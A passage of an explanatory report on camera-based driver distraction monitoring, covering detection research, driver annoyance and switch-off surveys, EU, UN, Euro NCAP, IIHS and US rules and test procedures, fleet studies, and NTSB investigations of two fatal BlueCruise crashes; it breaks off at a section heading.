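A second camera that films the road could supply the missing context. In *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection* (December 2025), Dontoh, Ivey and Aboah compared three video networks with and without a road view. They used five-second clips recorded in people's own cars. Annotators watched both views and gave each clip one of six labels: normal driving, stopped, head turned, hands off the wheel, using the radio or personal grooming. For the two-view version, the researchers stacked the road picture on top of the driver picture and fed both to the network as a single video.

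| Network | Accuracy, driver only | Accuracy, both views | Macro-F1, driver only | Macro-F1, both views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly | 43% | 53% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| SlowFast | 53% | 46% | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| X3D-M | 55% | 53% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The road view helped only SlowOnly, which uses four frames from each clip. SlowFast, which has an extra branch for fast movement, got worse when the road view was added. Dontoh and colleagues suggest that the moving road scene disturbed this branch. The best result on each measure came from a network given only the driver's picture. All the networks recognised a stopped car almost perfectly, but they often confused a turned head with grooming or using the radio, whether or not they had the road view.

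This result reflects poorly on stacking, but not on road context in general. The networks took 224 by 224 pixel images, so stacking left roughly half as many pixels for the driver, which alone could have lowered accuracy. Dontoh and colleagues recommend processing each view separately and combining the results later, but they did not test this. They don't report using different drivers for training and testing, so even 55% may be an overestimate for new drivers.

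Context can also come from rules instead of a larger network. Ahlström, Georgoulas and Kircher (2021), in *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm*, extended AttenD with several buffers. According to *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021), there is one for each place a driver needs to check: the windscreen, the side windows, the mirrors and the instrument cluster. Each buffer fills when the driver looks at its target and drains otherwise, and the driver counts as inattentive if any buffer is empty. The driver has to check the mirrors and sides more often near a slip road, where traffic joins from the side, and the speedometer less often at low speed.

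Ahlström and colleagues tested the method on 16 bus drivers in a simulator, using it to check that they were attentive before they took back control from an automated system. The test shows that the method can run in real time, but not how many false alarms it would give on ordinary roads. The method also depends on the camera system distinguishing glances at a mirror from glances at the windscreen. A carmaker could start with signals the car already has, for instance by allowing longer looks to the left while the left indicator is on. This would cost almost nothing, but it would not help drivers who forget to indicate.

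### Annoyance and switching off

Driver monitoring cannot warn drivers who have switched it off. *Is technology ruining new cars?*, an article by Passingham for the British consumer organisation Which?, reports the organisation's January 2025 survey of 1,584 car owners. In the survey, 32% turned off attention or drowsiness monitoring at least some of the time, compared with 46% for speed warnings and 42% for lane-keeping assistance. Some owners may have had older systems that monitor steering instead of the driver's face, so the share for camera-based systems could be higher or lower.

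A survey for Thatcham Research found milder views of driver assistance as a whole. Collision Repair Mag reports that 82% of 1,000 British motorists felt safer in cars with such systems, and that they rated drowsiness protection among the most helpful. But 23% found some functions distracting, irritating or intrusive, and 39% said they didn't need the systems themselves but were glad other drivers had them.

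Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitaler Aufpasser*, a German news agency report from July 2026, describes the new camera systems in a number of cars as extremely sensitive. According to the report, a short look at the scenery, a search for a song on the touchscreen or a glance back at the children quickly leads to constant beeping. Some testers called the systems extremely tiring and frustrating. Drivers can switch them off, but they come back on at the next start. The report doesn't include the number of warnings or the names of the cars, so it can't show how common the problem is. Some of the warnings may have been correct under the rules, since finding a song can easily take more than three seconds.

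Annoyance is a common reason for switching off other systems too. In an Australian survey reported in CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows*, 69% gave "annoying" or "distracting" as their reason. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* reports that some drivers switch a system off after one bad experience. If so, a carmaker needs to keep the average false alarm rate low and also find the roads and drivers with the most false alarms in a single hour.

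The evidence is weaker on warning fatigue, in which drivers leave a system on but stop responding to it. These surveys covered drivers' opinions and habits, but did not measure how quickly drivers looked back at the road after the first warning and after the fiftieth, or how many false alarms an hour lead them to turn the system off.

### Missed distractions and false warnings

Making any warning threshold more sensitive reduces missed distractions but increases false warnings. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham Research, told Passingham that making a car as safe as possible often conflicts with minimizing false interventions. A car that intervenes sooner is easier to insure but more annoying to drive. He was talking about driver assistance in general, but the same conflict applies to driver-monitoring cameras.

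How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how often drivers are really distracted. With 1.1 real events an hour, a system that detects 90% of them gives about one justified warning an hour. If it also gave 18 false alarms an hour, the rate in Ahsani and Khalaj's test, about 95% of its warnings would be false. For three in four warnings to be justified, it could give only one false alarm every three hours.

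A more sensitive system can protect drivers less overall if more of them turn it off. Suppose a sensitive system detects 95% of long distractions but 40% of drivers turn it off, while a calmer one detects 80% and only 10% turn it off. If drivers who turn the system off have as many long distractions as those who leave it on, the sensitive system catches 57% of all long distractions (0.95 × 0.6) and the calmer one catches 72% (0.8 × 0.9). These figures are invented, but a carmaker could measure the real ones in a trial, and they would be more useful than the detection rate alone.

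There is still a good argument for warning early. According to Seeing Machines, looking at things unrelated to driving for more than two seconds doubles the risk of a crash. A 3.5-second timer does not trigger a warning for many of these looks. But a two-second timer would trigger warnings during ordinary tasks. In Autocar's *The end of bings and bongs?*, Adriano Palao of Euro NCAP argues that drivers have legitimate reasons to turn off the radio or change the temperature, and that a system should not warn them for doing so.

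### More sensitive braking without an alarm

If a driver looks away from the road for two seconds, the car can respond silently by preparing to brake earlier. Suppose a car at 80 km/h approaches a stationary vehicle and its automatic brakes decelerate it at 8 m/s². If braking starts one second before the collision would occur, the car has 22 metres left and hits the vehicle at about 42 km/h. If braking starts 1.4 seconds before, the car has 31 metres left and just stops in time.

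An attentive driver may be about to steer around the obstacle, unlike one looking at a phone, so carmakers don't always make the car brake at 1.4 seconds. In Autocar, Palao makes the same argument about lane-keeping assistance, calling it "absolutely useless when I am in control" and saying that it should intervene only when the driver isn't paying attention.

Misclassifying an attentive driver as inattentive usually has no effect here, because the car brakes early only if there is also an obstacle ahead. Suppose the system makes this error 1% of the time, and an attentive driver gets close enough to an obstacle to trigger the earlier braking once every 10 hours. If the two are independent, the car brakes unnecessarily once every 1,000 hours. The real rate is probably higher, because drivers turn their heads most at junctions, where other vehicles are also close. Unnecessary braking is also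 worse than an unnecessary chime, because a car behind may hit the braking car.

Silent braking also doesn't bring the driver's eyes back to the road, and it doesn't help a car that drifts off an empty road unless lane-keeping assistance becomes more sensitive too. It relies on automatic emergency braking, which some drivers switch off. In a survey of 1,350 British motorists commissioned by a car dealer and reported in Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026), 21.3% said they disable it, and many complained that such systems were too aggressive.

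EU law requires a distraction warning, so a carmaker there can add silent braking but cannot replace the warning with it. A sensible design would make braking more sensitive after the driver has looked away for about two seconds, or when the camera's reading is uncertain, and sound the warning only when the single-look timer or the running total reaches its limit.

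## Legal requirements and safety-rating tests

A new car in the EU must warn a driver who looks down for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above. Euro NCAP's voluntary ratings cover much more, including phone use and sleep, and give most of their points to cars that also make braking or lane-keeping more sensitive. In both schemes, independent testers check a limited number of staged glances in good conditions. Carmakers supply nearly all the evidence on false alarms and on accuracy across drivers. The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring.

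### What EU law requires

Carmakers need approval from a national authority before they can sell a new type of vehicle in the EU. Delegated Regulation 2023/2590 sets the conditions for the advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW). It has applied to new types since 7 July 2024 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023*, 2023, main text). Norman (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction warning tech in cars* that every new vehicle, including trucks and buses, has needed the warning since 7 July 2026.

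The time limits are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023).

| Speed | Longest look before a warning | Distance travelled by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h or more | 3.5 seconds | 49 metres at 50 km/h |
| 20 to 50 km/h | 6 seconds | 82 metres at 49 km/h |

A carmaker may add up to 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that it has declared in advance. At 130 km/h, a five-second limit lets the car travel 181 metres before the warning.

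These limits apply only when the driver looks at an area that starts 30° below the horizontal at eye level. The area normally excludes the windscreen and windows, a 10° margin around them, and anything more than 55° to either side. The table applies this rule to the example cabin from the section on gaze, with a central screen added 65 cm ahead of the eyes and 30 cm below them.

| Where the driver looks | Angle below horizontal | Warning required |
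|---|---|---|
| Phone held above the wheel | 10° | No |
| Instrument cluster | 18° | No |
| Central screen | 25° | No |
| Phone in the lap | 61° | Yes |

A driver could watch a film on a phone held above the wheel, or stare out of a side window, without triggering the compulsory warning. Carmakers may enlarge the area where a gaze triggers the warning, and they should at least include the central screen, because using it can easily take more than 3.5 seconds.

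The rules don't cover repeated short looks either, so a driver who types a message in looks of 2.5 seconds, as in the previous section, may never get a warning. The timer must keep running through brief image errors and very short glances away from the area. The carmaker decides how long these interruptions can be, but must allow at least 50 milliseconds. At 30 frames a second, that minimum covers one wrong frame but not two.

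The European Commission says it set the requirements at an attainable level because the technology was still immature. It plans to adopt further requirements by July 2027. These may cover intermittent looks, cognitive distraction and turning to look behind.

The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. Drivers may switch off the warning or the whole system, but it must come back on each time they start the car. The regulation requires carmakers to minimise false warnings but sets no maximum rate.

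### The EU approval test

The carmaker first gives the authority a file describing the system, its limitations and the results of repeated tests with human drivers. The participants must represent the driving population, but the European Commission sets no minimum for the number of participants or the detection rate. Carmakers may use a simulator for these tests if they document how it differs from real driving.

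Testers then check the car with at least one driver. This person must have no glasses, hat, mask or beard unless the carmaker agrees to them, and their eyes must be near the position the designers assumed. The test therefore leaves out many of the drivers for whom cameras work worst.

In the test, the driver looks at up to 14 places in the cabin, including both knees, the lap, the passenger footwell, the air vents and the infotainment screen. The carmaker proposes the exact points. Testers try each point at 20 to 35 km/h and again at 50 to 65 km/h, after the system has judged the driver attentive for at least 15 seconds. The driver keeps looking until the warning comes or is at least three seconds overdue. With half a second allowed for measurement error, a warning counts as missed after 4 seconds at the higher speeds and 6.5 seconds at the lower ones. Points outside the warning area cannot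 cause a failure.

If the system misses a look, the testers repeat it up to twice, with the driver doing something different each time. The car fails only if the system also misses both repeats. If the system detects each look with probability p and its misses are independent, the chance of three misses in a row is (1 − p)³, so the chance of passing all 28 combinations of place and speed is (1 − (1 − p)³)²⁸.

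| Chance of detecting each look | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 16% |

The test is fairly good at rejecting systems that work badly for the test driver, but a system that misses one look in five will usually pass. If it misses looks at some places much more often than at others, its chance of passing is lower than the figure in the table. The procedure doesn't count false warnings, so a system that gave one every few minutes could pass, provided the driver had enough quiet time between looks.

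### The UN version

In March 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted UN Regulation 183, which is based on the EU's regulation, by 35 votes to none. The UN regulation covers prolonged looks away from the driving task (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2026). It was expected to enter into force on 20 October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *WP.29*, 2026).

UN regulations let a carmaker use one approval in many countries, but each country decides whether to make the equipment compulsory. EU and UN rules on distraction warnings may soon differ again. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN working group does not expect to start preparing further requirements before mid-2027, about when the EU plans to have adopted its own.

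### Euro NCAP's 25 points

Euro NCAP gives up to 25 points for driver monitoring and another five for controls that drivers can use without looking away from the road for long. The table adds up the scores in version 1.2 of the protocol, from July 2026. An intervention here means the car makes its safety systems more sensitive or takes control.

| Driver state | Warning | Intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
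| Long distraction | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Short distraction | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Phone use | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Drowsiness | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Impairment by alcohol or drugs | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Microsleep | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Sleep | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Unresponsive driver | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 7.5 | 17.5 | 25 |

A car that only warns can therefore earn at most 7.5 points. This weighting makes sense because many drivers find warnings annoying. For most of the intervention points, Euro NCAP requires the collision warning or automatic braking to act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than for an attentive driver. The change must take effect within one second of a continuous look away. In the previous section's example of a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 80 km/h, braking 0.2 seconds earlier would cut the impact speed from 42 km/h to about 30 km/h. If only the collision warning comes earlier, the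 benefit depends on how the driver reacts.

For long distractions, Euro NCAP scores head turns, eye movements and leaning separately. To earn the points for head turns unrelated to driving, a system must detect looks at both side windows, the passenger's face, the passenger footwell and the infotainment screen. A system that covers only the EU's compulsory area would not detect looks at the side windows, so it would get none of these points.

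Phone use has two levels. The basic level covers a phone on the driver's knee or lap, on a dashboard mount, in a charging dock or held low at the centre of the wheel. The advanced level adds phones held at the top of the wheel, in front of the instrument cluster or against the windscreen to one side. It excludes a phone held in the centre of the driver's view, where gaze tracking cannot distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road.

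In the last stage, once the system classifies a driver as unresponsive, the car gives a distinct warning and must start to take over within five seconds. It keeps its lane and its distance from traffic while it slows to a safe stop or below 10 km/h. If the distinct warning starts after six seconds of closed eyes, the takeover can begin as late as 11 seconds after the eyes closed. A car at 80 km/h travels 244 metres in that time.

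Euro NCAP is stricter than the EU about switching monitoring off, because it requires more than a single quick press of a button. It is more lenient about repeated warnings. If the car also intervenes, the carmaker may suppress further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first.

### One long-distraction test

Suppose a carmaker has declared that its system treats a look away as a long distraction after 3.5 seconds. Euro NCAP chooses the passenger-side window as the target, and the laboratory tests the car as follows:

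1. The test driver puts on a randomly selected accessory, such as a cap, and drives attentively for at least a minute so that the system can start.
2. On a straight track, at 80 km/h for instance, the driver watches the road for four seconds.
3. The driver turns to the window within 0.48 seconds, or 12 video frames at 25 frames a second. In a test of eye movement alone, the limit is 0.16 seconds, or four frames.
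4. The driver keeps looking at the window until the warning comes, for up to five seconds.
5. The laboratory compares the time of the warning with the declared 3.5 seconds. The tolerance is 0.2 seconds, so a warning at 3.7 seconds passes and one at 3.8 seconds fails.

The 0.2-second tolerance makes little direct difference to safety, because the car travels only 4.4 metres in that time. But it exposes systems that briefly lose track of the driver's gaze. If an error restarts the timer one second into the look, the warning comes at 4.5 seconds and the car fails. For short distractions the tolerance is plus or minus two seconds, because the system has to add up several looks.

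The laboratory tests at least half of the claimed targets for each type of movement, excluding driving-related targets such as mirrors. For long distractions, this means at least three head turns, one eye movement and one lean. A system that detected 80% of such looks would pass all five tests only 33% of the time, if its misses were independent. Carmakers cannot predict which targets the laboratory will test, so they have good reason to make detection on the track much more reliable than 80%.

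The sleep tests are less realistic. An alert driver closes their eyes with their head upright, for up to four seconds to simulate a microsleep and up to seven to simulate sleep. This checks whether the system times closed eyes correctly, but not whether it recognises a sleepy driver with a drooping head or half-open eyes. For drowsiness and drunkenness, Euro NCAP relies on the carmaker's description of the method, although it reserves the right to investigate in practice.

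### The carmaker's own figures

At least two months before testing, the carmaker sends Euro NCAP a dossier with its true positive rates and false alerts per hour. Euro NCAP suggests values for both but stresses that they are not pass criteria. The last column below shows how many hours of driving without a false alert would support each suggested rate at 95% confidence. If false alerts occur independently at a rate of r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3 / r.

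| Driver state | True positive rate | False alerts | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | 80%; 60% for eye movements to mirrors and dials | 1 in 20 hours | 60 |
| Short distraction | 60% | 1 in 20 hours | 60 |
| Phone use | 60% | 1 in 20 hours | 60 |
| Drowsiness | 40% | 1 in 2 hours | 6 |
| Microsleep | 40% | 1 in 100 hours | 300 |
| Sleep | 40% | 1 in 200 hours | 600 |
| Unresponsive driver | 60% | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |

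Euro NCAP suggests recording 60 to 200 hours of ordinary driving, half by day and half at night. This can be enough to check the false-alert rates for distraction, but not those for microsleep, sleep or unresponsive drivers. False alerts of these latter kinds matter because they could make the car slow down on a motorway.

The suggested true positive rates are so low that a system could miss six in ten sleeping drivers and still meet the guidance. The samples are also small, with ten test cases for each target. If a system detects 16 of 20 eye movements to the screen and glovebox, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, even if the cases are independent.

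An alert counts as false only if it doesn't fit the carmaker's own definition of distraction. If that definition includes long looks at a mirror, a warning to a driver checking for a gap in traffic counts as correct. False-alert figures may therefore leave out warnings that drivers find unnecessary.

The only independent check on false alarms is a drive on public roads. The test driver notes unjustified warnings, such as a distraction alert given while the driver is looking at the road. If Euro NCAP finds serious problems with driver acceptance, it may withhold or withdraw the points for that feature. The procedure sets no minimum length for the drive and no limit on the number of false warnings. A three-hour drive would probably expose a car that gives three false alarms an hour. It could not distinguish one false alarm every 20 hours from one every five hours, and it would reveal little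 about false alarms for drivers who look different from the tester.

### Sun, shadow and rain

Euro NCAP's track tests take place without rain or snow, with visibility above one kilometre and no strong shadows across the test area. The car may not drive towards or away from direct sun. These limits make results easier to compare between laboratories, and some matter more for tests of automatic braking than for tests of the cabin camera.

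They also exclude low sun and moving shadows, which are among the conditions most likely to make the camera fail. Rain is probably less of a problem for a camera inside the car, but it changes the light and may make drivers lean forward or squint. The procedure doesn't require tests in the dark either. The carmaker's dossier has to cover the full range of light, but the laboratory doesn't have to verify the extremes. The road drive may happen to include low sun or rain.

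The EU requires systems to work by day and night. However, its testers may simulate these conditions, and they may test a system only by day or only at night if daylight doesn't affect it. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier for separate results in low sun, under trees and at night, with the number of drivers tested in each condition.

### Safeguards for partial automation

EU law lets the ordinary distraction warning switch off while partial automation is active, provided the automation system has suitable driver monitoring of its own. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, rates such monitoring in its tests of partial automation.

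The tests focus on misuse and long lapses of attention. According to IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), testers cover the camera with black foil, drape cheesecloth over the driver's face and hang a weight on the steering wheel to imitate hands. They also have the driver look down at the centre of the wheel while facing forward, and hold a foam block the size of a phone. They normally repeat each test three times. Like Euro NCAP, IIHS avoids bad weather and low sun. It also tests only in daylight, and the driver wears no sunglasses when a test depends on eye tracking.

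IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that only one of 14 systems was rated acceptable, while two were rated marginal and 11 poor. The table gives the overall ratings and those in the three categories most closely related to monitoring, from IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*.

| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures |
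|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Good |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Marginal |
| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro | Poor | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
| Ford Adaptive Cruise Control with Lane Centering | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Marginal |
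| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Genesis Smart Cruise Control | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Lexus Dynamic Radar Cruise Control | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Mercedes-Benz Distronic | Poor | Marginal | Poor | Acceptable |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Marginal |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Acceptable |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable |
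| Volvo Pilot Assist | Poor | Poor | Poor | Marginal |

The overall rating is an unreliable guide to the quality of the camera system. The two Ford systems had the best monitoring and responded at once when testers covered the driver's face or the camera. Their overall rating was poor partly because of the safety-features category, which covers things like seat belts and automatic braking. NHTSA later investigated one of the two, BlueCruise, after fatal crashes. The Mercedes system had no driver camera, yet its monitoring rating matched that of BMW's system, which had a camera but didn't react when testers covered it.

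IIHS also allows much more time than the European schemes. A system meets the standard for attention reminders if it gives two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then adds a third or starts slowing the car before 20 seconds. At 113 km/h (70 mph), a car covers 314 metres in 10 seconds. Some systems respond much sooner. When a driver looked away and held the foam block in both hands, Lexus Teammate gave its first alerts after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16.

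The ratings apply to particular models from 2021 to 2024, and the Tesla software predates a December 2023 recall, so current versions of these systems may perform better or worse. The 2024 results appear to be the latest, since the IIHS (2026) news list for May to October mentions no new round of safeguard ratings.

UN Regulation 171 sets requirements for partial automation. In 2026 a UN working party submitted changes to the driver-monitoring rules for a vote in June. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway welcomed the improved monitoring but was concerned that allowing more hands-off driving might bring partial automation too close to automated driving.

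### The overdue American rule

No US federal standard requires new cars to detect distraction or sets a minimum accuracy for detecting it. However, in 2021 Congress gave NHTSA until 15 November 2024 to require technology that detects impairment without any action by the driver and then prevents or limits driving. The law allows up to three more years if a workable standard isn't possible by the deadline.

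NHTSA's February report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), gives no date for the rule. The agency had found no product on sale that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Carrier Management (2026) reports that even supporters expect the decision to slip to at least 2027, and carmakers would then have two to three years to install the equipment. A bill to repeal the requirement remained in a House committee, according to CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on*.

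NHTSA worries most about the number of errors, and warns that even 99.9% accuracy could produce millions to tens of millions of them a year. That estimate seems too low, because Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, and 0.1% of that is 227 million.

The report also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one for every 1,800 trips. If a system were right 99.9% of the time for both drunk and sober drivers, it would correctly flag almost 127 million trips and wrongly flag about 227 million, so nearly two-thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober.

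Testing is another obstacle, because American law requires an objective test whose result a carmaker can predict with certainty. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but says camera-based methods would need new test tools. The EU's tests use a human driver and allow repeats, which would be hard to reconcile with the American requirement because the result depends partly on how the driver moves.

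IIHS plans to include features that address impaired driving and other risky behaviour in the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. This could lead carmakers to fit such features in American cars before any federal rule requires them.

### China

China's voluntary national standard GB/T 41797-2022 sets performance requirements and test methods for systems that monitor driver attention. In September 2025 the country's industry ministry proposed a compulsory safety standard that would require cars with partial automation to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. The EU's requirement, by contrast, covers all new cars. A carmaker planning to sell in China would need to check the final text and its starting dates before choosing a camera.

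## Effects on driver behaviour and crashes

Monitoring cameras can change how people drive, especially in company trucks where a manager follows up on the warnings, but they have not yet been shown to prevent crashes. Even when a camera correctly detects that a driver is looking away, the driver may not respond by watching the road more, and watching the road more may not reduce crashes. Before a fatal crash in San Antonio in 2024, the car warned its driver twice in half a minute to look at the road. He looked back at the road each time, but still hit a stationary car at 120 km/h.

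### Fatigue cameras and coaching in trucks

The best-known field study of fatigue cameras comes from an Australian trucking fleet. *The Relative Importance of Real-Time In-Cab and External Feedback in Managing Fatigue in Real-World Commercial Transport Operations* (Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared three periods. In the first, cameras recorded signs of drowsiness, such as drooping eyelids, but gave no warnings. In the second, the system warned drivers with sound and vibration, and fatigue events were 66% lower than in the first period. In the third, staff who reviewed the alerts around the clock also told the company immediately, and fatigue events were 95% lower than in the first period.

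These are large effects on behaviour, but the study had no control group. Changes in routes, shifts or staff between the periods could account for part of the drop. The researchers counted events per trip and could not follow individual drivers, so some of the sleepiest may have left. The same cameras gave the warnings and detected the events, so anything that made drivers harder to monitor would have looked like an improvement. One of the researchers, Lenné, works for the supplier, Seeing Machines.

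Two American studies of coaching by managers used cameras that save a video after harsh braking or a sharp turn. Neither measured gaze. Hickman and Hanowski (2011), in *Use of a Video Monitoring Approach to Reduce At-Risk Driving Behaviors in Commercial Vehicle Operations*, followed drivers at two haulage companies for 17 weeks. The cameras recorded without feedback for the first four weeks. For the other 13, a light on the device signalled each event and managers discussed the videos with drivers. Safety-related events per mile fell by 37% at one company and 52% at the other. This study also had no control group, and it can't separate the effect of the light from that of the coaching.

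*Evaluation of an In-Vehicle Monitoring System* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2017), a study by government researchers, separated the effect of warning lights from that of supervisor coaching in 315 vehicles over about two years. Warning lights alone did not reduce risky driving measurably more than no feedback did. When supervisors also reviewed the videos with drivers, the odds of risky driving fell by about half compared with the control group.

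The evidence is stronger for coaching than for warnings alone, so the truck studies are a limited guide to private cars, whose drivers have no manager to coach them and can switch the warning off. The 66% drop in the Australian fleet is more relevant, but it comes from professional drivers on long trips who knew their employer had installed the camera. Warnings also affect sleepiness and distraction differently, because a driver looking at a phone can look up at once, but an alarm does not remove the need for sleep.

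### Attention reminders in partly automated cars

Drivers using partial automation quickly learn how to stop attention reminders, but that doesn't mean they learn to watch the road. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites a study of everyday driving by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that followed a small group of people who drove Teslas for a month. The drivers got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles (5 km) on average. As the weeks passed, they let fewer warnings escalate to a more urgent stage, but they also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a warning stopped.

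Those reminders relied on a steering sensor. Cameras should do better, since drivers can't stop their warnings by nudging the wheel. AAA, the American motoring association, found in 2022 that camera-based systems warned inattentive drivers sooner than steering-based ones. But AAA's own staff acted out the inattention, so the test measured detection and provided little evidence of how owners behave after months of use. Drivers can also defeat monitoring on purpose, which trials with cooperative volunteers don't measure.

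Several of the studies that NTSB reviewed found that drivers handle phones and screens more, and look away from the road for longer, when using partial automation than when driving manually. This shows why partial automation needs monitoring, but not how much monitoring helps. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the same automation with and without camera monitoring.

### Counting crashes

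None of these studies isolates an effect of driver monitoring on crashes, and sample size is one reason. Suppose 4% of cars crash in a year and cameras prevent one crash in ten. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the yearly crash rates without and with cameras, the number of cars needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about:

n = 7.85 × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

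Detecting a fall in the yearly crash rate from 4% to 3.6% would take 37,000 cars in each group for a year. But a reduction of one crash in ten would be exceptionally large, because police link only about 12% of American crashes to distraction. If cameras prevented a quarter of those crashes, the total would fall by 3%, and each group would need about 430,000 cars. A trial with a few hundred trucks can't detect an effect that small. Insurers and carmakers have enough cars to detect it, if they can match claims to the cars with active cameras.

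A 2024 IIHS study, summarised by NTSB, compared crash rates for cars with and without partial automation, though it did not test the effect of driver-monitoring cameras. It covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, comparing cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. After allowing for other differences, such as headlight quality, the study found no lower crash rate with partial automation. These models are too old to provide much evidence about current camera-monitored systems, but the result means that a safety benefit from partial automation cannot be assumed. If partial automation does not itself reduce crashes, any extra distraction it causes makes driving less safe overall, and monitoring has to offset that harm before it can produce a net benefit.

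Official crash reports can't fill the gap. American carmakers must report a serious crash to NHTSA if partial automation was active in the 30 seconds before it, but only once they know about the crash. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically. Ford, whose data programmes did not transmit airbag deployment, reported 35 incidents. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum. Crash rates per mile based on these counts would mostly reflect how well each company finds out about its crashes.

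### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

Both crashes that NTSB investigated involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. This mode works only on approved motorways, and a camera on the steering column checks that the driver is watching the road. If the driver looks away for five seconds, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime, though the chime comes three seconds after the warning if the driver is looking at the instrument cluster. If the driver still doesn't look up, a continuous sound and a vibration follow, and finally the car brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop.

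At 9:48 pm, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10 at 120 km/h in a 113 km/h zone. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane on a straight, lit stretch of road. It would have been in view for about 12 seconds, and some of its rear lights were probably on. Another driver had swerved around it shortly before. The Ford hit it without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died.

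The monitoring system saved the driver's gaze five times a second for the last five seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Duration | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
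| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

The driver watched the road for one second out of five. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It saved one image, from two seconds before impact, in which his left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. He was looking at the screen at that moment, so his eyelids were probably lowered because he was looking down. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

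The car had given him two audible warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for five or possibly eight seconds. The NTSB adds these looks to the four seconds in the table and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The first look began at least 34 seconds before the crash, so the period should be slightly longer, but he still looked away for about half of it.

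### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 am, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford at 117 km/h through roadworks on Interstate 95, where the limit was 72 km/h. She had been using hands-free mode for less than 90 seconds. A Toyota Prius had broken down in her lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

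She had received one audible warning, 26 seconds before impact. Throughout the final five seconds, the system recorded her gaze as on the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. Its single image, again from two seconds before the crash, shows her upright and facing forward with both eyes open. At the top of the image, her left hand holds a dark object, with her thumb wrapped around it. Only the lower part of the object is visible, and it has a straight bottom edge and curved corners. Her forearms appear to be resting on the steering wheel.

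The NTSB concluded that the object was probably a phone and that she was probably using it, but the evidence is indirect. Phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, though they wouldn't show most app use, and the investigators never obtained the phone. The strongest evidence is that she did nothing to avoid two stationary cars that she was supposedly looking towards. But she was also drunk, which could explain much of her failure to react even if she wasn't using a phone.

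### The test with a phone

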